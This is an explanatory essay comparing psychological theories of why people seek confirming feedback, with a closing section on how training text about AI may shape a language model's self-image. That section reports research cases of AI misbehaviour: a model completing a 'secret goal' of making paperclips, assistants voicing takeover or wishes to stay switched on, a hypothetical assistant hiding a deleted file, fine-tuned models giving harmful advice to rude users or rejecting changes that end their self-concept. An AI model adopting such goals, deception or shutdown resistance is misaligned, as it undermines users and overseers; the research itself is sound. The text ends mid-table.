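Swann co-wrote the meta-analysis and many of the studies in it, including ten of the 19 on feedback seeking, so his results are worth separating from those of other researchers. The averages below weight each study by its size.

| Feedback seeking | Studies | People | Self-verification | Self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-written by Swann | 10 | 761 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
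| By other researchers | 9 | 863 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Other researchers found self-verification at least as often and as strongly as Swann did, but their participants also showed a strong liking for praise that is almost absent from Swann's studies. The wish for confirmation therefore appears much stronger than the wish for praise in Swann's studies, but weaker in the other nine.

The zeros are probably part of the explanation, since five of Swann's ten studies have a zero for self-enhancement. Method may explain more of it. Five of the other researchers' nine studies asked people to rate how much they wanted each kind of feedback, and ratings tend to favour praise. Swann's team more often made people choose, and looked for participants with fairly extreme self-views because it expected self-verification to be weak in anyone else. Selecting such people is a sensible way to show that an effect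 exists, but it tells us less about how strong the effect is in ordinary people.

Most of the studies are also small. Half of the 19 had 79 participants or fewer, and one had 10. If the true correlation is 0.25, a study of 79 people has about a 60% chance of detecting it, and a study would need about 120 people to have an 80% chance. With so many small studies, those with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Kwang and Swann wrote to prominent researchers and mailing lists to ask for articles they had missed, but they report no statistical check for missing results. They also left out 26 studies of beliefs because the articles did not contain enough data.

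### The case that praise comes first

Constantine Sedikides, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, has long argued for the strength of self-enhancement. Sedikides (1993), in *Assessment, enhancement, and verification determinants of the self-evaluation process*, had people choose questions to ask themselves to find out what they were like. They picked more searching questions about their important good traits than about their important bad ones, and their questions tended to confirm the good traits. He concluded that self-enhancement was the most powerful influence on how people evaluate themselves, followed by self-verification. Sedikides, Skowronski and Gaertner (2004), in *Self-Enhancement and Self-Protection Motivation*, likewise call the motives to raise and protect one's opinion of oneself "more potent" than the motive to confirm it.

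Kwang and Swann object that prominent reviewers have treated Sedikides's 1993 article as definitive even though five of its six studies did not measure participants' existing self-views, a limitation Sedikides had acknowledged. The sixth study, with 120 participants, did measure them. They scored it at 0.50 for self-enhancement and 0.46 for self-verification, which is too close to show that either is stronger.

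They extend the objection to dozens of other studies, since roughly 70% of people in an ordinary sample have positive self-views and both theories predict that these people will prefer praise. This is a good point about which evaluations people prefer, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why so many self-views are flattering to begin with. Sedikides and Gregg (2008), in *Self-Enhancement*, cite a study in which drivers in hospital after accidents they had caused still thought they drove as well as anyone else. A wish for confirmation could explain why the drivers kept that opinion after the accident, but something else must have led them to form it.

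Flattering self-views need not come from a wish to look good. Sedikides and Gregg describe research in which people thought they were above average at riding a bicycle and below average at riding a unicycle, apparently because they considered how hard the task was for them and forgot that it was equally hard for everyone else. They argue that such habits of thought contribute to flattering self-views but do not explain them entirely. For example, people exaggerate more about the traits that matter most to them.

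Kwang and Swann name Sedikides and Gregg as the main proponents of the idea that self-enhancement overrides everything else. This is a little unfair. Sedikides and Gregg do call self-enhancement "a cornerstone of human psychology", but they expressly take no position on whether it comes first, and they concede that in some experiments people seem keener to self-verify than to self-enhance.

It also compares self-enhancement to eating. People can eat only what they can get, so eating little when food is scarce doesn't show that hunger is a weak drive. Similarly, a person with low self-esteem may badly want to believe a compliment but find no grounds for it. If so, her choice of the critic is weak evidence of how much she wanted the praise, and a correlation between self-views and choices cannot show which wish is stronger. This problem affects every figure in the meta-analysis, including those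 that favour self-enhancement, because feelings and choices also depend on what people believe and expect to happen.

Defenders of self-enhancement could reply that people's feelings are the best evidence of what they want, and that people clearly feel better when praised. Kwang and Swann see no reason to trust feelings above choices. They also suggest that praise feels good because it usually leads to something else, such as a job, a raise or a friend, so people may like it without wanting a better opinion of themselves. They say this needs testing. The same argument applies to choices, since someone could choose a critic for a reason other than confirmation, for example because an honest-sounding person seems more useful to talk to.

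### Newer studies and other cultures

Kwang and Swann's meta-analysis still seems to be the only one that pools direct tests of the two motives. It covers studies up to about 2009, before psychologists commonly preregistered their work by publicly recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance so that they could not adjust them to fit the results.

*Says Who?* (Szumowska, Wójcik and colleagues, 2022) reports two preregistered studies in which 342 adults with high or low opinions of their social skills received both favourable and unfavourable feedback on those skills. Participants preferred the feedback that matched their self-view when the contradictory feedback came from a student. This is the best modern evidence that the effect exists. When the contradictory feedback came from an experienced psychologist, the preference disappeared in one study and reversed in the other.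 The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the source, and a single average for the strength of self-verification may not mean much. Many of the older experiments used evaluators, such as other students, whom participants had no special reason to trust.

Markant (2025), in *Self-verification and the perceived reliability of uncertain feedback sources*, found a compatible pattern in an online study of 156 people, who received personality descriptions supposedly from an AI model. When the descriptions contradicted their self-views, they thought the source was less reliable and were less interested in hearing more from it.

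*Robust preferences for information that violates one's self-perception*, a recent preprint, reports five preregistered studies in which people preferred information that contradicted their self-views. The first study had 58 Israeli psychology students, a sample size based partly on Kwang and Swann's estimate of the effect. The students answered questionnaires about 16 traits and received invented scores, some close to their self-ratings and some about 30 points higher or lower. They then said which questionnaires they would like to take again, and any preference, for or against, cost them part of a small bonus. The researchers had predicted that students would pay to retake the questionnaires whose scores matched their self-ratings. Instead, the students paid to avoid those questionnaires and to retake the ones whose scores differed. They were keenest to retake the ones with scores below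 their self-ratings.

The students also thought the contradictory questionnaires were inaccurate, so this result may be less damaging to the theory than it looks. People may want to retake a test that underrated them in order to correct the score, much as Swann and Hill's participants argued with a partner who had misjudged them. The study also had no condition in which a questionnaire confirmed a clearly negative self-view, since the matching scores concerned traits on which students had rated themselves either very high or in the middle. It therefore doesn't show whether people who think badly of themselves prefer criticism. In a later study in the series, participants gave up money to hear from a valid algorithm that might contradict them, which is harder to explain as an attempt to correct a score. Perhaps people are more curious about a machine's assessment of them because it cannot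 disrupt a friendship.

Evidence from outside Western countries is scarce. Psychologists have argued about whether East Asians self-enhance less than Westerners. Sedikides and Gregg accept that East Asians describe themselves less favourably, but point out that they still rate themselves above average on the qualities they value most. If East Asians do care less about praise, the wish for confirmation should be relatively stronger in East Asia, but no study seems to have directly compared countries on both motives. Kwang and Swann included a study by Brown and colleagues on self-esteem in different cultures, but used only its American participants.

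The closest evidence concerns people with a "dialectical" view of themselves, who readily accept contradictions in their own character, such as being confident with friends and timid at work. *Self-verification and contextualized self-views* reports that the more dialectically people saw themselves, the more their judgements favoured feedback that confirmed a negative view of how they behaved in a particular situation. In a second study, women but not men showed a similar bias toward feedback that confirmed a negative view of themselves in a particular relationship. Neither pattern would appear in an experiment that measured only global self-esteem, so researchers comparing cultures will first have to find out which self-views matter most to people in each culture.

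## Why people choose confirmation: a motive, an inference or a control loop

A woman who thinks badly of herself could have several reasons for picking the evaluator who agrees with her. Swann thinks she wants the reassurance of being seen as she sees herself. Gregg thinks she picks the critic because she believes him, though she would much rather he were wrong. The sociologists Peter Burke and David Heise think people work rather like thermostats, acting whenever the treatment they get drifts away from a setting. The standard experiment is consistent with all three accounts, so it cannot distinguish between them.

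### What people said while choosing

To find out why people choose the evaluators they do, Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler in 1992 had people with positive and negative self-views think aloud into a tape recorder while they chose between a favourable and an unfavourable evaluator. Four raters sorted the reasons in these remarks into categories, which the researchers used to settle on a final set. A second group of raters then scored the remarks against that set.

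Two of the categories matched Swann's reasons for wanting a stable self-view. The epistemic category covered people who felt reassured that they knew themselves, and the pragmatic category covered people who expected the meeting to go smoothly. According to the second group's ratings, people with positive self-views chose admirers partly for confirmation and partly because they liked the praise. People with negative self-views chose critics for confirmation alone and rarely mentioned wanting to improve.

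Gregg doubts the coding. From a footnote, he infers that perhaps only one of the four raters came up with the epistemic category independently. The researchers decided whether a rater's category matched the one in their theory, and they gave no rule for keeping some categories and dropping others. The epistemic category was also hard to apply. It described a speaker who felt at ease because the evaluator had confirmed his self-view, so a rater had to guess at a feeling the speaker might never have mentioned. Gregg suspects that raters used it for remarks that fitted nowhere else.

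The researchers printed three remarks to illustrate the category. One speaker said that the critic "better reflects my own view of myself", a second that she would feel "more at ease" with someone who could judge her for what she was, and a third that the critic "pretty much has me pegged". Only one mentions ease, but all three call the critic accurate. Researchers usually print their clearest examples, so this is a telling point for Gregg.

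People's explanations of their choices do not settle why they choose confirmation, because people tend to give presentable reasons. "He is right about me" sounds more sensible than "I need someone to agree with me". Swann also thinks the wish for confirmation can influence people without their noticing it, in which case they could not report it.

### Believing a critic without wanting him to be right

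Gregg calls his alternative "raison oblige theory", after *noblesse oblige*, the idea that rank brings obligations. He starts by noting that people often do things they don't want to do. If a man spends a free evening on paperwork because he has to, nobody would infer that he has a drive to do paperwork. Gregg argues that people have similar rational obligations about what to believe. They have to accept some things they wish were false, and they are not entitled to believe others just because they want to.

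Gregg's example is a duckling who is sure he is ugly and longs to be a swan. One duckling thinks him beautiful and another thinks him ugly. He would love the admirer to be right but is convinced the admirer is wrong, so he cannot treat that opinion as evidence. If he wants to learn about himself, he has some reason to talk to the critic and none to talk to the admirer. In a footnote, Gregg adds that the duckling does become a swan and has no identity crisis, although Swann's theory implies that he should.

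The time-pressure results fit this account, since judging whether praise is true takes time. The effect of certainty fits too, because the surer people are of a self-view, the more obviously wrong a contradictory opinion will seem.

Some of the best evidence for Gregg's view comes from Swann's own laboratory. In two of the depression studies, how accurate people found an evaluation predicted which evaluator or profile they chose, but how desirable they found it did not. Jennifer Bosson and Swann studied ordinary participants and found that perceived accuracy fully accounted for their choice of feedback. Defenders of the motive reply that people find feedback that fits their self-views accurate because they want confirmation. That is possible, but the simpler explanation is that people find a statement accurate when it agrees with what they already believe.

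However, Gregg's account does not explain why someone who believes a critic is right would want to hear more from him. Gregg says only that feedback must be believable to be worth having, but if Ruth already knows that she is disorganised, a man who will tell her so has nothing new to offer. Gregg needs the further premise that someone who is right about one thing is likely to be right about others.

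Findings on marriage are harder for Gregg to explain. Swann, De La Ronde and Hixon found that people's commitment and closeness to a spouse were unrelated to how perceptive they thought the spouse was, which is surprising if people value a spouse's opinion because they think it correct. Gregg replies that the researchers asked how perceptive the spouse was in general, not how well the spouse understood the person answering. He adds that the result is equally hard for Swann to explain, since people can't feel confirmed by someone who seems to have misread them.

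In two studies, Gregg also asked people directly whether they wanted feedback to be true. In one, 179 participants, mostly women students, completed a self-esteem questionnaire and then imagined hearing two sets of statements about themselves, one flattering ("Generally, I consider you to be a rather fine person") and one harsh ("As a person, I don't think much of you"). They rated how each set would make them feel, how believable it was, whether they would want it to be true and whether it would disturb their sense of who they were.

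People with low self-esteem found the criticism more believable and the flattery less believable than other people did, with correlations of about 0.4. They did not expect criticism to upset them any less. They also liked the criticism slightly less and were slightly less keen for it to be true, with correlations of about 0.2, whereas Gregg takes Swann's theory to predict the opposite. They expected any feedback to disturb their sense of who they were, including criticism that agreed with their view of themselves.

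(One sentence in the article states the main correlation backwards, with criticism becoming more plausible "as self-esteem increased". The rest of the article makes it clear that this is a slip.)

The other study, of 141 high-school students and their parents, examined specific self-views. Participants said whether they thought they were attractive or unattractive, or intelligent or unintelligent, then imagined that a person named Chris had formed an impression of them that agreed or disagreed with their own. Those with negative self-views again found criticism more plausible and flattery less so, this time with correlations of about 0.5. Everyone wanted Chris to be right when he was flattering and wrong when he was critical.

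Few participants in this study had the negative self-views the theory is about. Only a quarter thought they were unattractive, and fewer thought they were unintelligent. If half of the 141 participants rated their looks, about 18 thought they were unattractive, and about nine of those read that Chris agreed.

Self-views also did not predict how much participants wanted to see Chris again. On Gregg's account, people with negative self-views should have been relatively keen on a critical Chris, as they are in the standard experiment. The imagined version did not reproduce the behaviour that both theories are meant to explain, so it is weak evidence about the cause of that behaviour.

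Gregg's question also tests a stronger claim than Swann needs. Gregg reads the theory as implying that people want their negative self-views to be true, but Swann's claim is that they want other people to share those views. A woman with a chronic illness may badly want her doctor to agree that she is ill and still wish she were well. Gregg's studies show that people with low self-esteem do not wish to be worthless, but they leave open whether these people want others to see them that way.

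### The inference in numbers

This example shows how much a person's existing belief can explain on its own. Suppose Ruth is 90% sure that she is bad at planning. She meets an evaluator who is equally likely to be a reliable judge, right 90% of the time, or a guesser, right half the time. He gives his opinion of her planning.

Among 1,000 hypothetical women in Ruth's position, 900 are inept and 100 are capable. Half of each group meet a reliable judge, and the other half meet a guesser. Reliable judges praise 45 of the inept women and 45 of the capable ones, while guessers praise 225 inept women and 25 capable ones. Of the 340 women who receive praise, 270 are inept and 90 have met a reliable judge. So a woman who hears praise should be 79% sure that she is inept and only 26% sure that her evaluator is reliable. The same method gives the figures for criticism.

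| What the evaluator says | Ruth's belief that she is inept | Her belief that he is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 50% |
| Praise | 79% | 26% |
| Criticism | 95% | 62% |

When an evaluator praises Ruth, her opinion of the evaluator falls more than her opinion of herself rises. She uses what she knows about herself to judge the evaluator, as anyone would with a stranger who misjudged their height. In this example she has no wish for confirmation and makes no mistake in her reasoning.

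In the standard experiment, participants receive both opinions at once. If Ruth hears praise from one stranger and criticism from another, the opinions cancel out and she is again 90% sure that she is inept. But she now thinks that the critic has a 60% chance of being reliable and the admirer only 21%. If she wonders about another trait, such as whether she is a good listener, she expects the critic to be right 74% of the time and the admirer 59%. This gives her a reason to meet the critic, which fills the gap in Gregg's account.

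Now suppose that Ruth is wrong and is actually capable. An admirer then has a 64% chance of being reliable and a critic only 17%. Her false belief has led her to rank them in the wrong order, so she takes her next question to the critic. From then on she gets worse information, because she isn't consulting the people who could have corrected her belief.

Enough praise would still change Ruth's mind. Three compliments, each from a different stranger, would lower her confidence that she is inept to 41%. So inference can only explain why a false self-view lasts if Ruth hears little praise, or if she handles it less carefully than the ideal reasoner in the example.

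Markant's paper contains a model of this kind, in which a reliable source is always right. The model also assumes, plausibly, that after each piece of feedback people remember how much they trust the source but forget how that trust depends on the truth about themselves. Ruth, for example, remembers that her colleague is a poor judge but forgets that she thought so only because he praised her. If he praises her on one job after another, an ideal reasoner with Ruth's starting beliefs would think herself more likely capable than inept after the fourth compliment. Someone who forgets in this way would need nine, and most colleagues give up before then.

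The calculation also reproduces Swann's prediction about certainty. If Ruth were only 60% sure that she was inept, a single compliment would lower her certainty to 39% and leave her trust in the evaluator almost unchanged, at 46%. If she were 99% sure, the compliment would lower her certainty only to 98%, and her trust would fall to 18%.

Markant found signs of the same pattern in an online study of personality descriptions from an invented AI model. Contradictory feedback lowered trust more when it concerned central traits on which participants had firm opinions, such as friendliness, than when it concerned less central ones, such as being finicky. But participants were also more interested in hearing about their positive traits than their negative ones, a preference the theoretical model does not include. Most had favourable opinions of themselves, so the study tests how people judge sources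 but provides little evidence about negative self-views in particular.

### Identity as a thermostat setting

Burke's identity control theory describes a control loop like a thermostat's, which compares the temperature with a setting and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. In the theory, the setting is the "identity standard", a person's idea of what she is like. She compares how she perceives others treating her with this standard and feels distress if the two differ. The distress leads her to change how she behaves until the treatment matches the standard again.

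Other people supply the input to this loop. Robinson, Smith-Lovin and Zhao (2020), in *The role of the other*, describe how identity researchers treat partners both as people in matching roles and as sources of the appraisals through which a person sees herself. A teacher, for instance, needs her pupils to behave like pupils and needs to see that they think she can teach.

The loop works in both directions, so too much praise should upset people as much as too little, as Burke and Harrod found in a study of newlyweds. Burke also allows the standard to change, though much more slowly than behaviour. If Ruth's colleague keeps treating her as organised whatever she does, her view of herself should gradually move towards his. Control theory therefore includes an explanation of how self-views change, which Swann's theory has to add separately.

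Heise's affect control theory turns the gap into a number. People rate any person or action on three scales: how good it is, how powerful and how lively. The scales run from about −4 to +4. Their settled ratings are called fundamental sentiments, and the ratings they would give in the light of what has just happened are called transient impressions. The gap between the two is the "deflection":

D = Σ (fᵢ − τᵢ)²

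Here f is a fundamental sentiment, τ is the matching transient impression, and the sum covers the three scales for each part of an event. When a colleague praises Ruth, the parts are the colleague, the praising and Ruth, so the sum has nine terms.

Ruth's own three terms alone show how this works. Suppose she rates herself as an organiser at −1 for goodness, −1 for power and 0 for liveliness. Praise makes her seem +2, +1 and 0, so the deflection is 3² + 2² + 0² = 13. Criticism makes her seem −2, −2 and 0, so the deflection is 1² + 1² + 0² = 2. People act to keep deflection low, so Ruth should prefer the critic. Because the differences are squared, mild overpraise causes little deflection compared with extravagant praise.

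In Heise's theory, how a person feels depends partly on the impression an event creates and partly on how that impression compares with her settled view, so a compliment can please Ruth even while it produces a large deflection. Dawn Robinson and Lynn Smith-Lovin tested this combination in *Selective interaction as a strategy for identity maintenance* (1992). They found that people with low self-esteem felt better after praise than after criticism but still tended to prefer the critic's company. Swann counts it among the replications of his own finding. The study shows that one mechanism can, in principle, produce the split between feelings and choices that Swann and colleagues proposed two systems to explain.

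A control loop is close to a motive, and Burke and Heise make the same predictions as Swann on most questions. They differ on what drives the behaviour. In Swann's account, people want confirmation because it makes the world predictable and relationships smooth. In a control loop, a gap between self-view and feedback is enough to produce action, whether or not closing it benefits the person.

### Where the predictions differ

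Much of the evidence fits all of these accounts. For example, *Selective Integration of Social Feedback Promotes a Stable and Positively Biased Self‐Concept* reports that people adjusted their self-ratings more after feedback that agreed with their self-views than after feedback that did not. People would do this whether they wanted confirmation, found contradictory feedback implausible or resisted a gap between the feedback and their self-views. However, the accounts make different predictions in four situations.

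**Praise from an expert.** Swann writes that people seek confirmation more when the evaluator is credible. Someone with low self-esteem should therefore be warier of praise from an expert than from a stranger. If people instead draw inferences, she should be more willing to hear the expert's praise. Suppose Ruth is 95% sure that an evaluator is reliable. His praise would lower her belief that she is inept from 90% to 55%, but her trust in him only to 87%.

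The experiments in *Says Who?* support the inference explanation, since people stopped preferring the assessment that agreed with them when an experienced psychologist had written the other one. According to Science in Poland's *Me, myself and I*, laboratory participants with negative self-views significantly preferred the psychologist's favourable assessment, but online participants did not. The researchers also found that preferences depended on how much authority each participant granted to psychologists and to herself.

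The study of wages points the other way, since people with low self-esteem tended to leave employers who knew their work well and kept raising their pay. But an employer who raises someone's pay usually expects something in return, while a psychologist who writes one report does not. The two results are compatible if people are happy to read a credible compliment but reluctant to live up to it. That would weaken Swann's epistemic reason but not his pragmatic one.

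People treat advice the same way on subjects unrelated to themselves. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* reports that people who did not find out whether they had been right preferred advisers who agreed with them. This suggests that a general habit of judging sources by agreement partly explains the results of Swann's experiments. Participants who had to choose between an adviser who agreed with them and an accurate one varied widely in their preferences, so the habit is not a simple craving for agreement.

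If people choose critics only to learn about themselves, they have little reason to correct a stranger who thinks too well of them and whose opinion doesn't matter. Someone who wants confirmation, or who acts to close the gap between the stranger's opinion and their view of themselves, should try to correct the stranger. In Swann and Read's experiment, participants who thought themselves dislikeable drew especially cool reactions from people they believed liked them, the kind of overcorrection a control loop would produce. The mildly depressed students who asked about their weaknesses after praise fit this pattern too.

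Gregg explains such corrections by proposing that people feel it is wrong to leave others, especially a spouse, under a delusion. This is plausible in a marriage but less so with a stranger. The explanation still relies on a motive, but one concerned with honesty rather than identity. Researchers could test it by having participants learn that a stranger is mistaken about a third person. If Gregg is right, participants should want to correct that mistake too.

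**How praise feels.** Disbelief alone should leave people fairly unmoved by praise, but praise should be unpleasant if it frustrates a wish for confirmation or creates a large gap between feedback and self-view in a control loop. Gregg emphasizes that people with negative self-views report enjoying praise and disliking criticism about as much as everyone else. Ayduk and colleagues suspected that such reports were unreliable, since people may say what they think they ought to feel, so they looked for physical signs of distress.

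Researchers ran the same mock job interview with 82 students at Berkeley and 69 at Harvard. Each student gave a speech to two interviewers and then answered questions for five minutes. Following a script, the interviewers smiled, nodded and praised the speech for half of the students, and frowned and told the speaker to be clearer for the others. The researchers compared each student's blood pressure during the questions with a reading at rest.

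Students felt worse after criticism than after praise, whatever their self-esteem, but their blood pressure response varied with self-esteem. After criticism, blood pressure rose more in students with higher self-esteem. Among those with low self-esteem, it rose more after praise than after criticism, but this difference was only marginal (p between 0.05 and 0.10). The significant result was the interaction between self-esteem and feedback (p = 0.017), based on readings from 115 students. During the speech, the interaction was in the same direction but not significant.

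The students' facial expressions gave less support. Coders who watched the Berkeley recordings without sound thought students with high self-esteem looked much unhappier after criticism than after praise. Feedback made little difference to the expressions of students with low self-esteem, who looked, if anything, slightly happier after praise. Ayduk and colleagues write that the pattern reversed in people with negative self-views, but their coefficients for facial expressions show no reversal.

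The Harvard students also made collages, which six artists judged for creativity. Students with low self-esteem made more creative collages after criticism than after praise, a significant difference. The researchers suggest that feedback which contradicts a self-view uses up energy that people could put into the next task.

Ashokkumar and Swann describe this study as showing that people with negative self-views felt "threatened" by praise and "galvanized" by criticism. That goes beyond the data, because average blood pressure can rise in both states. To tell them apart, researchers usually also measure how much blood the heart pumps and how constricted the blood vessels are.

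Ayduk and colleagues accept that students with low self-esteem may have discounted the praise and felt worse for that reason, which would explain the result without a wish for confirmation. The students may also have doubted that they could keep doing well. The researchers took the readings while the students were answering questions from interviewers who had just told them how good they were, and such doubts could have made them tense, much like the people with low self-esteem who grew anxious after a success. The study makes it harder to believe that unwelcome praise has no effect on people, but it does not identify what bothers them.

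If people seek confirmation because it makes the world feel predictable, as Swann's epistemic reason holds, they should seek more of it when something unrelated makes their world less predictable, such as a reorganisation at work that has nothing to do with their performance. The other accounts don't predict this, because a reorganisation changes neither how plausible Ruth finds a critic nor the gap between how she is treated and how she sees herself. An experimenter could test this by disturbing some participants' sense of control with an unsolvable puzzle or confusing instructions, then offering them the usual choice between admirer and critic.

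Which explanation is right matters for treatment. If people with depression are defending an identity, a therapist has to make change feel safe before offering evidence for it. Gregg argues that if they are reasoning from a false premise, it is needlessly discouraging to tell therapists that their patients want to stay as they are, and the task is to find evidence that those patients can believe.

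## How text about AI could become a language model's self-image

People build their self-views partly from how others treat them and partly from their own record. A language model begins with neither, but its training text includes decades of science fiction about computers that lie to their makers, and articles by researchers who fear that real systems will do the same. Some of those researchers worry that training on such text makes a model behave as the text describes. Whether that process has anything in common with self-verification depends on how a model comes to speak as "I".

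### From predicting text to speaking as an assistant

The first stage of training a language model is pretraining. Developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of books, web pages, forum threads and code. To show that this requires more than grammar, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. A model can continue it reliably only if it has learned to multiply.

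Predicting people works the same way. Suppose Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a model needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants. Researchers use the word "persona" for a character that a model can write as. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as whatever persists across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona if her values stay the same.

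After pretraining, a model can only continue documents. To make it act as an assistant, developers give it a document formatted as a conversation and have it write the assistant's lines. In 2021 Askell and colleagues did this by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful answer.

Developers now also change the model itself in post-training. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), this may include training on selected conversations, rewards based on human judgements, and training to follow a written specification of how the assistant should behave. Some developers add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training, in which they train the model on a smaller batch of selected text.

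Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue that post-training creates the assistant by picking out and refining a character the model could already produce. *The Assistant Axis* offers some support for this. Its researchers had models answer in the role of many different characters, recorded the models' internal activity, and found a direction in that activity that separates the default assistant from the rest. Marks and colleagues report that the same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to correspond to helpful, professional humans.

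If so, the assistant inherits its values from fragments of many speakers, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that some of those values may be unintended. Those speakers may include fictional machines. In one test, researchers wrote the opening words of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". A machine that sacrifices everything to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded that goal.

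But the researchers had already supplied the secret, so the test shows only which goal the model treats as likely for an AI with something to hide. It is harder to dismiss their other observation, that assistants early in post-training sometimes produce statements that they want to take over the world to make more paperclips.

### Turner's hypothesis

A model is misaligned if it acts against what its developers and users intend, for example by deceiving them. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that descriptions of misaligned AI in the training text make a model more misaligned. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher writing as TurnTrout (2025), argued for this concern in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He argued that if a model learns during pretraining to predict articles forecasting that advanced AI will have bad goals, it is more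 likely to take on such goals itself.

In the proposed route, a language model first learns from pretraining text how AIs are said to behave, and post-training then teaches it that the assistant is an AI. Whatever it has learned about AIs would therefore bear on how it writes the assistant's responses.

A 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues shows that a model can act on a description it read in training. They trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German" but included no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German. In a similar experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a model called Llama Nemotron on documents stating that Llama Nemotron adds a certain kind of annotation to its code only when it is being evaluated. The model then added the annotations when the researchers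 told it that it was being evaluated, or when it could infer this.

Both experiments repeated one simple claim about one named assistant many times. Ordinary text about AI is vaguer and contradictory, since it also includes product manuals and stories about loyal robots. The experiments therefore show that text about AI can shape a model's self-image, but not how much ordinary text does so.

Some readers objected that a capable model will learn about deception anyway, so there is little point in keeping such text from it. Turner replied that this misses his point. He accepts that a model can know what deception is, but is concerned that training on text that describes AI as deceptive will strengthen whatever in the model produces deception. He compares limiting such text to training a model on more mathematics than code, which nobody would call an attempt to hide code from it.

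Another reader, Bronson Schoen, raised a better objection, based on evidence that Turner had used himself. Researchers had estimated which training texts most influenced a model to say that it would prefer to stay switched on. The most influential was a script involving HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But the next was a story about a man dying of thirst who faces a snake and hopes for a quicker death. A model can learn about self-preservation from any story in which someone struggles to live, and no developer could remove all of those.

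The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who write about AI takeover, argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that any one story is a tiny part of the training data, and that companies can clean that data if later experiments show a serious effect. Turner agrees that people need not stop writing about the danger, and doubts that their silence would make a difference among trillions of words. This is a good argument against self-censorship, but it has little bearing on the hypothesis, which concerns the effect of all such text together.

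Turner himself called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Researchers have since tested it by varying the amount of training text about good and bad AIs.

### Three ways of living up to a description

Suppose that a model's training text is full of AIs that cover up their mistakes. While working as a programmer's coding assistant, the model accidentally deletes a file and then reports that everything went well. At least three processes could have produced this cover-up, though people might say that the model has lived up to its self-image.

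The model could be predicting a character, writing what an AI in this sort of text would do next, just as it would write David's reply to Linda. If so, its conduct should depend on which character the conversation suggests. An instruction to answer as a scrupulous bookkeeper should reduce the cover-ups, even though the model has still learned the same stories about AI. The misconduct should also resemble the fiction, as the paperclips do.

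A self-description could also affect conduct. A model that has learned a statement about itself, such as "I am an AI that people cannot rely on", might change its behaviour in ways the statement doesn't cover, much as Lecky's poor speller acted in keeping with his idea of himself. If so, researchers should be able to change what a model does by changing only its description of itself, without showing it examples of the behaviour, and the change should fit the content of the description.

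Finally, the model could be seeking confirmation of its self-description, as Swann believes people do. It would then try to correct anyone who disagreed with that description. If the programmer thanked the assistant for its honesty, the assistant would protest or tell a more obvious lie, and if offered two evaluators, it would pick the one who had called it dishonest. Neither of the other processes requires this reaction to praise.

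Even that reaction would be hard to interpret. Pretraining text contains many people who dismiss compliments, so a model that dismissed one might only be predicting what such a person would say. To distinguish this from self-verification, researchers would need to show that the model defends its own description more than that of a character it has been playing for ten minutes.

Turner's hypothesis requires only that a model predict a character or that a self-description spread. Both processes are closer to behavioural confirmation than to self-verification. But Snyder and Swann's participants changed because somebody treated them as hostile, whereas a model can pick up an expectation from text without anyone treating it in any particular way.

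### Traits from human characters

The evidence for character prediction extends beyond stories about machines. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that had already been through post-training, on 6,000 short stories. In each story, one human asked another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser was helpful until the other person insulted him, and then gave subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone.

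The researchers then tested the model as an ordinary assistant on subjects the stories had not covered. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the figure for rude users was 0.9%. In one example, a user with a circuit breaker that kept tripping turned rude, and the assistant recommended bypassing the breaker.

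Next the researchers tested which characters have the most influence. They trained another model, Kimi-K2.6, on 8,000 stories. Half were about helpful people who started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and half were about dismissive people who talked about crows. The researchers chose silly habits so that the model could have learned them only from the stories. The assistant talked about bees in about 50% of conversations and crows in about 10%. But when the researchers instructed the model at the start to be dismissive, it talked about crows more often than bees. It had learned both habits, and its persona determined which one appeared more often.

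Character prediction would lead us to expect this result, but the researchers think it may conflict with Marks and colleagues' account. In that account, training should change the assistant by providing evidence about the assistant, and a story about Alex and his bees is evidence only about Alex. Habits seem to pass between characters who resemble each other, even when a story about one is not evidence about the other.

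Resemblance also affects which stories are worth worrying about. A story about a courteous human secretary who quietly falsifies the accounts may do more harm than one about the Terminator, which is an AI but otherwise has little in common with a chatbot. A search for text about AI would not find the secretary story. The researchers similarly write that bad behaviour may have more influence if an assistant-like character displays it. However, they used a few thousand stories at the end of a model's training. It is still unclear whether resemblance matters as much in pretraining, where any one kind of story is a tiny part of the text.

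### Changing only the description

To test whether a self-description can affect behavior, researchers have to change the description without demonstrating the behavior. Hao and Ho (2026) did this in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* by changing what a model means by "I". The word has no obvious meaning for a model. It might refer to the parameter file, the current running process, the family of related models, the model's objective or its preferences.

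They wrote 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs for each of these five meanings. In the pairs for parameters, the model is its parameter file and ends when no copy of the file exists. They removed any answer that expressed a preference, intention or value judgement, or that claimed to be conscious. They then fine-tuned five openly available models on each set, which made 25 altered versions.

In the main test, an operator proposes a change that would end one of the five things and leaves the decision to the model. The operator adds that both options meet the team's requirements, so the model has no practical reason to refuse. The table shows how much more often each altered version rejected the proposal to end the thing it had learned to call "I" than the unaltered models did.

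| What "I" refers to | Proposal | Change in rejections (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
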